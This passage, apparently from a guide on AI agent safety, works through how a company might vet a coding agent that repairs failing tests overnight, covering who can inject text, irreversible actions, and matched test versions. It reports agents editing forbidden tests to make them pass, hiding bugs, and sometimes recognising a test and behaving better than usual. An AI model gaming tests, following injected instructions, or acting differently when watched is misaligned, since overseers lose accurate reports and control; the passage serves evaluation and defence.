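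An agent might also maximize only in some contexts, and an average can hide this. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that, across their models, agents took forbidden shortcuts in 1.9% of ordinary tasks and 17.6% of blocked ones. If an agent has these rates and 5% of its tasks are blocked, its overall rate is 0.95 × 1.9% + 0.05 × 17.6%, or about 2.7%. That looks only slightly worse than the ordinary rate, although the blocked tasks produce about a third of the shortcuts.

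An agent that fits the framework poorly can be harder to control. A maximizer should respond to incentives, so a penalty for hiding bugs ought to deter it. An agent acting from habit may not respond to the penalty until someone retrains it.

### The coding agent, worked through

A company that wants to let the coding agent repair failing tests unattended overnight can do most of the safety analysis without determining what the agent's goals are.

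The agent is the model, the scaffold and any sub-agents. The user, the code, the web and the company's servers are its environment. Notes that the agent saves to disk could count as part of the agent or part of the environment, but it is safer to treat anything that someone else can edit as a percept.

**Percepts an outsider can write.** The company should then ask who can put text in front of the model:

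| Source of text | Who can write it |
|---|---|
| The request | The user |
| CLAUDE.md, auth.ts and the test file | Anyone whose changes the company accepts |
| Output of the test run | Also the makers of any outside software that the tests use |
| Web pages and public bug reports | Anyone |
| The summary after compaction | The model, drawing on everything above |

The last row is easy to overlook. A summary could keep an instruction from a web page but omit its source, and the model would then be unable to distinguish the instruction from the user's request.

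**Actions that cannot be undone.** Version control can reverse an edit to auth.ts, but not a message that contains a password, a published software package or a deletion from the live database. The worst case is a session in which the agent reads text from strangers and can take one of these actions. If the agent reads hostile text in 500 sessions a month and follows it in 1% of them, there are five bad sessions a month, which is too many if the agent could delete the database in each. The company can protect against both accidents and injected instructions by withholding the database password or requiring a person's approval, provided the agent can't get round the measure.

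**Intended and actual measure.** The company wants working code and honest reports, so its performance measure should penalize the agent for hiding a bug. The measure that shaped the agent in training may have been closer to "the tests pass". Both measures give the same result whenever the repair works, so ordinary sessions provide very little evidence of which one the agent follows.

The company needs cases where the measures disagree, and the matched task versions in *Instrumental Choices* are a good model. In every version, the instructions forbid editing the tests. The agent can repair the bug only in version 1, because in the others the bug is in a shared file that it may read but not change. Version 3 adds a protected copy of the tests that decides the result, and the prompt explains this, so editing the visible test achieves nothing. Version 4 is version 2 plus a tool for handing the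 problem to a person.

| What drives the agent | 1: repair possible | 2: repair impossible | 3: editing can't help | 4: can hand over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the tests to pass | Rarely edits tests | Usually edits | Rarely edits | Usually edits |
| Doing what the user wants | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
| A habit of editing tests | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Reluctance to stop without a result | Rarely | Often | Rarely | Rarely |

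The fourth row matters because its remedy is simple. In a small follow-up by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, the Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 blocked runs, but in only 4 of 18 when they had an approved way to report the obstacle. A reminder of the policy worked equally well.

Two hundred runs of each version would easily distinguish a 2% rate from an 18% rate. The agent might still recognize the test and behave better than usual. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of such awareness in only 11 of their 1,680 transcripts, but it may not always show in a transcript.

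The runs would probably also miss rare behaviour. Something the agent does once in 1,000 sessions has about an 82% chance of never appearing in 200 runs. The company should therefore keep the approval step on the database even if the agent never edits a test during the runs.
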